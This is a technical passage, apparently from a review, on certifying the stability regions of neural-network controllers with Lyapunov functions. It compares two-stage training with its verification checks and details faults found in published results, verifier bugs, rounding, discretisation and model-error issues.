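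The program keeps a limited number of the worst states and trains the networks to make V fall at them. Other loss terms keep V near its earlier value at the equilibrium and near 1 on the edge of the box, so that this training does not distort the region found in the first stage. In the example command on Li and colleagues' code page, the controller's learning rate is a tenth of V's, so the second stage mostly adjusts V and changes the controller only a little.

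This refinement takes longer than the first stage in the six-dimensional systems. On the planar quadrotor it averaged 3.3 hours, compared with 1.6 for the first stage. But on the cartpole it took less time than the first stage, 53 minutes compared with 74.

### Three checks on the same models

Li and colleagues check each trained model in three ways, starting with the weakest:

1. **Simulation.** They draw random states with V at most c₂, simulate the trajectories and see whether they converge.
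2. **Gradient search.** They run a strong search for states that violate the conditions: V must fall everywhere between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory may leave through the edge of the box.
3. **Proof.** They run α,β-CROWN on the same conditions.

They applied these checks to complete models and to models trained with part of the method missing. The table gives the share of runs that passed:

| System | Training | Simulation | Gradient search | Proof |
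|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | first stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cartpole | both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | first stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | both stages | 100% | 100% | no result |
| Either | both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either | second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first-stage models passed every simulation but failed every search, so simulations alone could not have distinguished them from the finished models. A simulation tests whether the controller brings the system to its target, while a search tests whether V falls everywhere in the band. V can rise briefly on a trajectory that still converges, so a model can pass the first test and fail the second. The first-stage controllers may already have been stable throughout their regions, even though their certificates failed to prove it. The low learning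 rate for the controller in the second stage is consistent with this possibility.

Simulation is also limited to the sampled starting states, and each run ends after a finite time (50 seconds in the code page's Van der Pol oscillator example). However, it does not depend on whether V is a valid certificate, because V is used only to choose where the trajectories start.

If the gradient search finds no counterexample, that is evidence that every trajectory from the region reaches the set where V is at most c₁. A proof establishes it. The proof implies the search result but not quite the simulation result, although Li and colleagues describe it as implying both. It doesn't cover what happens after a trajectory reaches that set, and only the simulations test whether the system then settles at the target.

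For systems with up to four state variables, the gradient search predicted well whether a proof would succeed. Li and colleagues trained models for seven such systems with five random seeds each, and the proof succeeded for all 35 finished models. If the runs were independent trials with the same failure rate, that rate would be below about 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the verifier could shrink each region slightly during the proof, so the proven regions were not always exactly the ones found in training.

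### Six and twelve state variables

For the three systems with six state variables (the planar quadrotor, PVTOL and the ducted fan), every finished model passed the simulations and the gradient search, but none has a full proof because the verifier's bounds on the products in V̇ are too loose. Neither training stage tightens these bounds. In their later tutorial, Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on counterexamples may be hard to verify, and report that certified training can make verifying a planar quadrotor five times as fast.

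The planar quadrotor does have the partial proof mentioned earlier, for the set where V is at most 0.2. In the published version, Li and colleagues use a wider band, from 0.2 to 0.21, and the proof took 29 hours, half as long as in the first version. This is already useful to someone who mainly wants to know that the quadrotor will not fly off. But convergence requires V to fall from the outer threshold of 0.89 to the inner one of 0.096. The proved band covers only about 1.3 per cent of that range, and the evidence for the rest comes only from the gradient search.

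The paper's headline result is that its regions are between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods, but some of these comparisons are between a region that has only passed a search and regions that have a proof. This is true of the planar quadrotor, which gives the 150,000 figure, and of PVTOL, where the factor is about 380. For the cartpole, where the new and earlier regions all have proofs, the new region is 330 times as large, or about 4.3 times as wide in each direction.

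The fixed box also explains a large part of the gap. Yang and colleagues' box for the planar quadrotor has a volume of about 2,700, while the new region averages 6.6 million. Even a region that filled the old box would have been about 2,400 times smaller than the new one. The angles also do not wrap around, so a pendulum that has made one full turn counts as being in a different state from one that has not. With a box that reaches 30 radians in each direction, the area includes the same physical position several times.

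Simulation and gradient search gave different results for the three-dimensional quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the region, and all of them converged. But even after a long second stage of training, longer searches with more restarts often found violations. The models they released for this system had only first-stage training, and their table of training times lists no second-stage time for it. The reported region, with a volume of about 1.2 billion, therefore appears to be a first-stage region whose certificate would fail the gradient search.

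If the million starting states were sampled uniformly from the region, the results show with 95 per cent confidence that trajectories from less than 0.0003 per cent of it fail to converge within the simulated time. That is strong evidence that the controller usually works. In twelve dimensions, however, a cube with that share of a box's volume can be about 35 per cent as wide as the box.

*Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* uses a different kind of certificate. It trains a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and verifies a contraction region in all ten dimensions, in which neighbouring trajectories draw closer together. The method verifies a whole block of states at once by checking the 2ⁿ corners of a set of matrices, or 1,024 corners for ten variables. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation. The missing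 proofs for the six-dimensional systems therefore do not reflect a general limit on neural controllers, though they may reflect a limit on proving the conditions used in two-stage training with large networks.

### Trimming the thresholds during the proof

Small violations can remain close to c₁ and c₂ even after the second stage. Bisection would need a fresh run for every new threshold, so Li and colleagues let the verifier adjust the thresholds during a single run:

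1. Take a batch of undecided blocks and compute certified bounds on V and V̇ in each.
2. Remove every block on which the bounds prove that V falls, that V is above c₂, or that V is below c₁.
3. Among the blocks that are left, take the one with the worst bound on V̇ and search it for a real counterexample.
4. If the search finds one, where V has the value v, move the nearer threshold just past it. Either c₁ rises to slightly above v, or c₂ drops to slightly below it.
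5. Split the undecided blocks and return to step 1.

The search in step 3 covers one small block instead of the whole box, so it is more likely to find violations that training missed. Moving a threshold only removes states from the claim, so every block that has already passed stays proved.

For the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², a run might start with an inner threshold on V of 0.01 and an outer threshold c₂ of 1.05. The outer threshold is too high because V rises at every state beyond 1. If the verifier finds a counterexample at x = 1.01, where V is about 1.02, the run lowers c₂ because it is the closer threshold. With a margin of 0.03, c₂ drops to about 0.99. V falls at every state where its value is between 0.01 and 0.99, so the rest of the run can finish the proof without rechecking a block such as 0.5 to 0.8.

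According to the code page, the thresholds can even start at 0 and 1. But the method works well only if the violations are near the edges of the band. If the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.98, a single violation at V = 0.5 lowers c₂ to just under 0.5 and discards all the states with higher V, even if V decreases at nearly all of them. The second stage therefore has to remove violations from the middle of the band.

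The appendix gives an example of the final thresholds for each system, with the volume inside c₁ that the conditions leave out:

| System | Excluded volume | Share of region | Thresholds c₁ and c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.038 | 0.014% | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.015 | 0.025% | 0.0106 and 0.99 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 0.36 | 0.012% | 0.022 and 0.98 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 0.17 | 0.016% | 0.0103 and 0.98 |
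| Path tracking, large torque | 0.040 | 0.03% | 0.0105 and 0.99 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 0.057 | 0.08% | 0.0108 and 0.99 |
| Cartpole | 0.0154 | 0.003% | 0.0068 and 0.95 |
| PVTOL | 0 | 0% | 0.003 and 0.90 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0 | 0% | 0.096 and 0.89 |
| Ducted fan | 0 | 0% | 0.0058 and 0.89 |

The trimming seems to have been slight. In the code page's commands for the Van der Pol oscillator, training uses thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99, and the proof uses 0.0106 and 0.989. The appendix calls all the thresholds verifiable, but those in the last three rows are not proved, because those systems passed only the search.

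The volumes listed as zero in those rows could also be well above zero. Li and colleagues estimated them from 50 million random states, none of which fell inside c₁ for the six-dimensional systems. The planar quadrotor's final box has a volume of about 4.2 billion, so if the states came from that box, each one represents a volume of about 85. Finding none inside c₁ then shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the excluded set has a volume below about 250, which is several times the volume of the whole region that Shi and colleagues certified for the same quadrotor. A set of that volume could be 18 per cent as wide as the new region. Neither the search nor the partial proof shows that the quadrotor settles at its target once it is inside the excluded set.

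For the cartpole, an excluded volume of 0.0154 corresponds to only about 16 of the 50 million states, so it is uncertain by roughly a quarter. It would also be 0.005 per cent of the average cartpole region, not 0.003 per cent.

### Success over five seeds

Most of the results in earlier sections describe one trained model per system. Li and colleagues ran their own method and its rivals with five random seeds each, which gives a first idea of how often training succeeds. Huan Zhang is a co-author of the two-stage method and of both main rivals, so the group knew the rival programs well. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average size of the region:

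| System | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Two-stage method | Check passed by the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 80%, 1.4 | 80%, 20 | 100%, 58 | proof |
| Double integrator | 60%, 18 | 60%, 130 | 100%, 303 | proof |
| Pendulum, large torque | 100%, 71 | 80%, 488 | 100%, 2,947 | proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 60%, 217 | 40%, 306 | 100%, 1,169 | proof |
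| Path tracking, large torque | 100%, 24 | 60%, 15 | 100%, 122 | proof |
| Path tracking, small torque | 100%, 15 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 74 | proof |
| Cartpole | not run | 20%, 0.93 | 100%, 306 | proof |
| PVTOL | not run | 80%, 50 | 100%, 19,100 | search |
| Planar quadrotor | 100%, 2.3 | 80%, 45 | 100%, 6.6 million | search |
| Ducted fan | not run | not run | 100%, 43,100 | search |
| 3D quadrotor | not run | not run | 100%, 1.2 billion | simulation |

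With only five runs per system, a method that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The totals are more informative. On the six systems with two state variables, where every success means a proof, the two-stage method succeeded in all 30 runs, Yang and colleagues' method in 25 and Shi and colleagues' in 21.

Some of the competing methods' failures may come from how Li and colleagues set them up. On the pendulum, Yang and colleagues' method produced a region of 217 with the small torque limit but only 71 with the large one. Any controller that respects the small limit also respects the large one, so a well-tuned method should do at least as well with more torque. Shi and colleagues had reported 239 for the same method with the large limit. Shi and colleagues' own method also did worse in Li and colleagues' runs on the small-torque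 pendulum, averaging 306 instead of the published 458. Li and colleagues may have tuned the methods less carefully, or the published figures may have come from unusually good runs.

The paper also lists Wu and colleagues' method, with a 100 per cent success rate. The average regions listed for it match those in the 2023 paper, which used ten seeds, so Li and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the method.

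The conference slides by Li and colleagues list a success rate of 0 per cent for Yang and colleagues' method on the cartpole and for Wu and colleagues' method on the planar quadrotor. The paper's table has dashes for both entries, which mark systems that a competing method did not cover and could not easily handle. The zeros are therefore not evidence that these methods were tried and failed.

### Neural-NPV Control: stopping at a 1 per cent violation rate

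Neural-NPV Control, the 2026 method of Niloy and colleagues, also trains in two stages but relies on weaker final checks. It handles systems whose dynamics depend on a measurable, time-varying parameter θ, such as the mass of a rocket burning fuel. Both the controller and V take θ as an input. V must fall for every allowed value of θ and every allowed value of its rate of change. The rate enters V̇ linearly, so checking the rate's extreme values is enough.

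The first stage starts from a controller that imitates LQR and trains it on counterexamples found by gradient search over the whole box. It stops when fewer than 1 per cent of the searched states violate the decrease condition and the collection of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. The second stage searches for counterexamples only in the candidate region, the states where V is at most 1 for every θ, and tries to enlarge that region. It stops when the violation rate is again below 1 per cent and the region has stopped growing.

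Niloy and colleagues tested a pendulum whose motor varies in strength and a quadrotor with six state variables and three varying disturbance forces. The final gradient search produced a million states for each system. About 1 per cent of them violated the decrease condition by more than a tolerance of 0.001. Niloy and colleagues count this result as a pass.

This result fails as a Lyapunov proof. One per cent of a million states is 10,000 violations, and a single violation is enough to refute the certificate. The system may still be stable, because the condition requires V to fall at a minimum rate, and at some of these states V may be falling too slowly rather than rising. But the search gives no reason to think the regions would pass an exact check in their present form.

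The evidence for stability comes from simulation. Niloy and colleagues simulated a million starting states from each region and another million from each full box, and all of them converged. But the region is supposed to work for every permitted course of θ, and the simulations used only one course for each system. The quadrotor's was demanding, since the disturbances changed several times faster than the limits used in training. The pendulum's was milder:

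θ(t) = 0.6 + 0.4 cos(0.25t)

At the start, θ is 1 and the motor can produce about six times the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The motor is weakest after 12.6 seconds, when θ is 0.2 and it can produce 1.2 times that torque. If the simulations all began at t = 0 and the pendulum settled within a few seconds, they never tested a difficult start with a weak motor.

Niloy and colleagues say they did not use a formal verifier because their region depends on a maximum over θ, which current tools do not directly accept as a condition. A simpler condition would avoid this problem by requiring V(x, θ) to fall at every pair (x, θ) in the box where V(x, θ) is at most 1, and requiring trajectories to stay in the box. V would then remain at or below 1 along every trajectory from the region, however θ changed. This condition has the same form as those α,β-CROWN already checks. It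 would also close a gap in the second stage's search, which covers only states where V is at most 1 for every θ. A trajectory can leave that set even while V is falling at the current θ. For the pendulum, the verifier would have to cover three dimensions, two for the state and one for θ. For the quadrotor, it would have to cover nine, three more than in the systems for which Li and colleagues could not complete a proof.

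## Published regions that failed when re-examined, and what a correct proof still assumes

A verifier proves only the statement it is given. In three published cases, other researchers later found a fault in that statement or in its assumptions. One program checked the wrong set of states, and two controllers did not hold the system at its target.

### PVTOL: a minimum in place of a maximum

Wu and colleagues' 2023 method leaves only a small box around the equilibrium out of its check. For PVTOL, the planar aircraft with six state variables, the states to check were those with

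0.1 ≤ max |xᵢ| ≤ 1

The maximum is over the six coordinates, so a state belongs to this set if at least one coordinate is 0.1 or more from zero. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the coordinate closest to zero instead of the one farthest from it, so it checked a state only if all six coordinates were at least 0.1 from zero.

In two dimensions, the intended set is a square with a small square hole in the middle. The faulty code would check four separate squares in the corners and miss the cross between them. In six dimensions it checked 64 corner boxes, which together fill 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the full box. It left the other 47 per cent unchecked, although the intended hole is only a millionth of the box.

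The unchecked part contains every state with a coordinate near zero. Three of the coordinates are velocities, so it includes every state in which the aircraft is at rest. It also makes up far more than 47 per cent of the region the paper reported, because that region is small and surrounds the equilibrium. A cube with the reported average volume of 0.011 would extend about 0.24 from zero along each axis, and 96 per cent of it would be unchecked.

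At best, the check showed that an aircraft starting in one of the corner boxes eventually reaches a state where some coordinate is within 0.1 of zero. The aircraft could meet this condition by passing through the right height while tilted and falling. A stronger solver or a stronger search of the same 64 boxes would not have revealed the error, because both would have tested the same weak statement. Comparing the code's set with the intended one at ten random states would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of exposing it.

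Yang and colleagues found the error in the code released by 10 December 2023 and could reproduce the paper's results with that code. Wu and colleagues corrected it in a version dated 29 December, but Yang and colleagues could not get training for PVTOL to finish successfully with the correct set of states. The largest system that the 2023 method certified is therefore the four-dimensional cartpole. Shi and colleagues later certified PVTOL with a different method, CT-BaB.

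### Path tracking: a controller that cannot turn at the target

The second fault concerns Chang and colleagues' vehicle, which has to follow a circular path. Its state consists of its distance d from the path and its heading error θ, and both are zero at the target. But a vehicle on a circle has to keep turning, so the steering input at the target cannot be zero. Shi and colleagues list a speed of 2, a path radius of 10 and a vehicle length of 1 for this benchmark, which gives

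rate of change of θ = 2u − 2 cos θ/(10 − 2 sin θ)

At d = θ = 0 this is 2u − 0.2, so holding the vehicle on the path takes u = 0.1. Chang and colleagues' released code used a linear controller without a constant term,

u = k₁d + k₂θ

which gives u = 0 at the target whatever the weights are. Li and colleagues point out that the same formula is correct for the inverted pendulum, which needs no torque when it is upright. They also cite an open issue on the code's public page that describes the error.

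A vehicle that starts exactly on the path with u = 0 drives off along the tangent. The controller then corrects it, and the vehicle settles where k₁d = 0.1, which is 0.1 to one side of the path if k₁ = −1. The closed-loop system may therefore be stable around this offset state instead of the intended one on the path.

An exact check can miss this because it leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. The one-dimensional system shows how, if we add a small constant push:

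next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + 0.01

The state now settles at about 0.02 instead of 0. With V = x², κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.81, the decrease condition fails only between about −0.007 and 0.022. If the check excludes states within 0.1 of zero, all the others pass. The proof then shows that trajectories get within 0.1 of zero, but it does not show that they converge to zero.

A check that included states closer to zero would find violations, but retraining V could not remove them. At x = 0.02 the next state is the same as the present one, so no function V can decrease there. The designer has to change the controller's formula, but could easily mistake these violations for the usual numerical trouble near the equilibrium.

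### Actor-critic models: pushing away from the target

In 2024, Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab published an actor-critic method, which trains a controller (the actor) together with a function that evaluates it (the critic, here also the Lyapunov function). Li and colleagues found nothing in the method that ensures the controller's output at the target is the input needed to hold the system there. They tested the released models, and none met this condition.

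The clearest case is the double integrator, an object on a line whose acceleration is the input u. Staying at rest at zero requires u = 0, but the released controller gives u(0) = 0.3733, which pushes the object away from its target. This is more than a third of the input limit of 1 in Li and colleagues' version of the system. One second of this constant input would move the object by about 0.19. For the Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit model with two state variables, the output is −0.0633 where it should also be 0.

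One evaluation of the controller is enough to detect this fault. Li and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, prevent it with a controller formula that gives the required input at the target for any weights.

Li and colleagues conclude that the convergence guarantees of both continuous-time methods are unsound. They therefore measured their two-stage method's large gains in region size only against discrete-time methods.

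### Bugs in the verifier

Even when the statement is right, the verifier's code may be wrong. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the answer to a difficult verification problem in advance. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for a whole benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver Marabou used.

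To test verifiers on problems with known answers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks that contain deliberate counterexamples. The networks are classifiers, and the property to prove is that small changes to an input never change the predicted class. The training has two goals that pull against each other:

- At a randomly chosen point near the original input, the network must predict a particular wrong class, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the point easier to find.
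- At the altered inputs that gradient search finds, the network must predict the correct class.

Training only on the newest results of the search often undid earlier repairs, so Zhou and colleagues kept the results of several recent rounds. After training, they ran a stronger search and discarded every planted counterexample it found. They also included problems without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not assume every property was false.

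The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the people who created the benchmark also develop α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN checked the regions of Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, and Marabou checked the docking controllers of Mandal and colleagues. The bugs do not show that any of those proofs is wrong, since they may affect only operations or settings that the proofs did not use. But the benchmark also leaves much of a stability proof untested. The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used only standard layers and ReLU neurons. A Lyapunov condition may also contain sines, products and derivatives, and a mistake in the bounds for any of these could produce a false proof.

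The 206 counterexamples also show that training against a gradient search can leave violations that even a stronger search misses. Zhou and colleagues planted these violations on purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary controller training leaves similar ones.

The competition discourages false claims through its scoring. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so answering raised a tool's expected score only if the answer was at least 94 per cent likely to be right. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore not penalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

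### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Lyapunov's theorem is about real numbers, while computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. The network that runs on the hardware therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof. Two programs can also get different results from the same weights if they add numbers in a different order.

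The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. Between 512 and 1,024, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart and 64-bit numbers are about 10⁻¹³ apart. In the pendulum example on Yang and colleagues' code page, V reaches about 700 at the edge of the region. If the decrease condition holds there by 0.00001 when V is computed in 32 bits, rounding alone could account for the margin, unless the verifier rounds every bound in the safe direction. α,β-CROWN can run in 32 or 64 bits.

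The 2026 competition had a rule for counterexamples that depend on rounding. The organisers recomputed each network's output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the condition for a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still received full points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle which borderline counterexamples are real.

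A designer can usually keep rounding errors from invalidating a stability region by choosing ρ slightly below its largest valid value. In the original one-dimensional system, that value is about 0.8974, and an error of 10⁻⁴ in the decrease condition changes it by only about 0.0001, so ρ = 0.89 leaves more than enough margin. Rounding matters most close to the equilibrium and when a search for the largest provable ρ pushes the region up to its limit.

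### Discrete steps for a continuous system

Treating continuous motion as a series of steps can cause much larger errors. Shi and colleagues use steps of 0.05 seconds for most systems and 0.01 seconds for the planar quadrotor and the output-feedback systems.

The pendulum formula calculates the next angle from the current angular velocity and ignores acceleration during the step. At the larger torque limit, the motor can accelerate the pendulum by about 160 radians per second squared, so the formula leaves out about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, of motion over a 0.05-second step. The formula for the planar quadrotor with full state information includes the effect of acceleration on position, and its step is shorter.

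Such an error can turn an unstable system into one with a valid certificate. Take the system ẋ = x + u with a controller that measures x every 0.05 seconds and holds u = −40.5x until the next measurement. The simple step formula gives

next x = x + 0.05(x − 40.5x) = −0.975x

V = x² falls by 4.9 per cent per step, so the certificate is valid for κ = 0.04. But the exact solution of the differential equation takes x to −1.025x after one step, so the real state overshoots zero by a little more each time and grows about twelvefold in five seconds.

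With κ = 0.1, the check would have rejected this controller. For this system, any controller of the form u = −kx that passes with κ = 0.1 also stabilises the real system. A larger κ therefore gives some protection against errors in the step formula, but one still has to calculate whether it is large enough.

Continuous-time certificates avoid the step formula, but they assume the controller reacts at every instant. A digital controller updates its output only at intervals, so its behaviour also differs from the behaviour assumed in the proof.

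### Errors in the model

The verifier also takes the equations of motion as given, and Shi and colleagues state that they assume the dynamics are known. In practice, masses, friction and motor strength are measured with some error, and a small error can recreate the equilibrium fault described above. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues set the hovering thrust of each of the four rotors to a quarter of the weight, about 1.19 newtons. If the real aircraft is 1 per cent heavier, this thrust is too small, and at the target the aircraft starts to accelerate downwards at about 0.1 metres per second squared. It can come to rest only where the controller supplies the missing thrust.

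Even the published equations can be ambiguous. For the planar quadrotor with full state information, Shi and colleagues print the vertical acceleration as

(cos θ · (u₁ + u₂) − g)/m

For the lidar version, they print

cos θ · (u₁ + u₂)/m − g

At the given mass of 0.486, hovering requires a total thrust of 9.81 under the first formula and 4.77 under the second. The first is probably a printing error, since the second is the standard equation. But a region proved for one formula may not hold under the other, so anyone repeating the check needs the equations used in the code.

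### Certificates that allow for disturbances

A certificate can include a margin for such errors. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues add a disturbance w to the closed-loop system, which becomes next x = f(x, w). The disturbance could be a gust of wind, or the difference between the model's next state and the real one. The decrease condition then becomes

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ limits how much the disturbance can add to V in one step. Let ν be the largest value of ψ(w) for any permitted disturbance. The theorem requires two more things: the next state must stay in the box, and ν must be at most κρ. If V(x) is at most ρ, then

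V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ

so the state never leaves the region, even if the disturbance changes at every step.

For the one-dimensional system, the disturbed version is

next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + w

Write g for the undisturbed part, 0.5x + 0.5x³. For any a above 0,

(g + w)² ≤ (1 + a)g² + (1 + 1/a)w²

because 2gw is never more than ag² + w²/a. With ρ = 0.81, g² is at most 0.819x² in the region. Choosing a ≈ 0.098 makes the first term at most 0.9x², as κ = 0.1 requires, and leaves ψ(w) = 11.2w². The requirement that ν be at most κρ = 0.081 then allows disturbances of up to 0.085 in either direction.

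The table repeats this calculation for other regions, with the best a for each. The last column gives the largest disturbance for which the region is invariant.

| ρ | Region | Disturbance the certificate allows | Disturbance the region withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | \|x\| < 0.71 | 0.137 | 0.177 |
| 0.70 | \|x\| < 0.84 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| 0.81 | \|x\| < 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| 0.89 | \|x\| < 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.052 |

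A larger region tolerates less disturbance. Raising ρ from 0.81 to 0.89 widens the region by 5 per cent but cuts the certified disturbance by more than two-thirds. A method that maximizes only the region's size will therefore tend to produce one with very little tolerance for error.

Exceeding the limit can make the system unstable. With a constant disturbance of 0.1, a state that starts at 0.9 moves to about 0.91, 0.94, 0.98 and 1.07. Because it is then past 1, it would keep growing even if the disturbance stopped.

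The guarantee is also weaker than convergence to zero, because V is only sure to fall to about ν/κ, as with a numerical tolerance. For disturbances of up to 0.01 and ρ = 0.81, the state ends up within about 0.11 of zero. The system with the constant push settles at 0.02, which is consistent with this guarantee but not with convergence to zero.

α,β-CROWN can check the new condition in the same way as before, over a box of pairs (x, w). Each component of the disturbance adds a dimension, though. A planar quadrotor with full state information and a separate disturbance on each of its three accelerations would need a nine-dimensional check. That is one dimension more than for the lidar quadrotor, whose exact check was already slow.

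The designer also has to supply the limit on w. For the error of a step formula, the designer can derive the limit on how far the real motion strays from the formula in one step from the exact equations. For wind, friction or an uncertain mass, the limit has to come from experience or from measurements of the real system. Engineers can take only finitely many measurements, so they may miss the conditions in which the model is least accurate, just as a gradient search may miss a violation.
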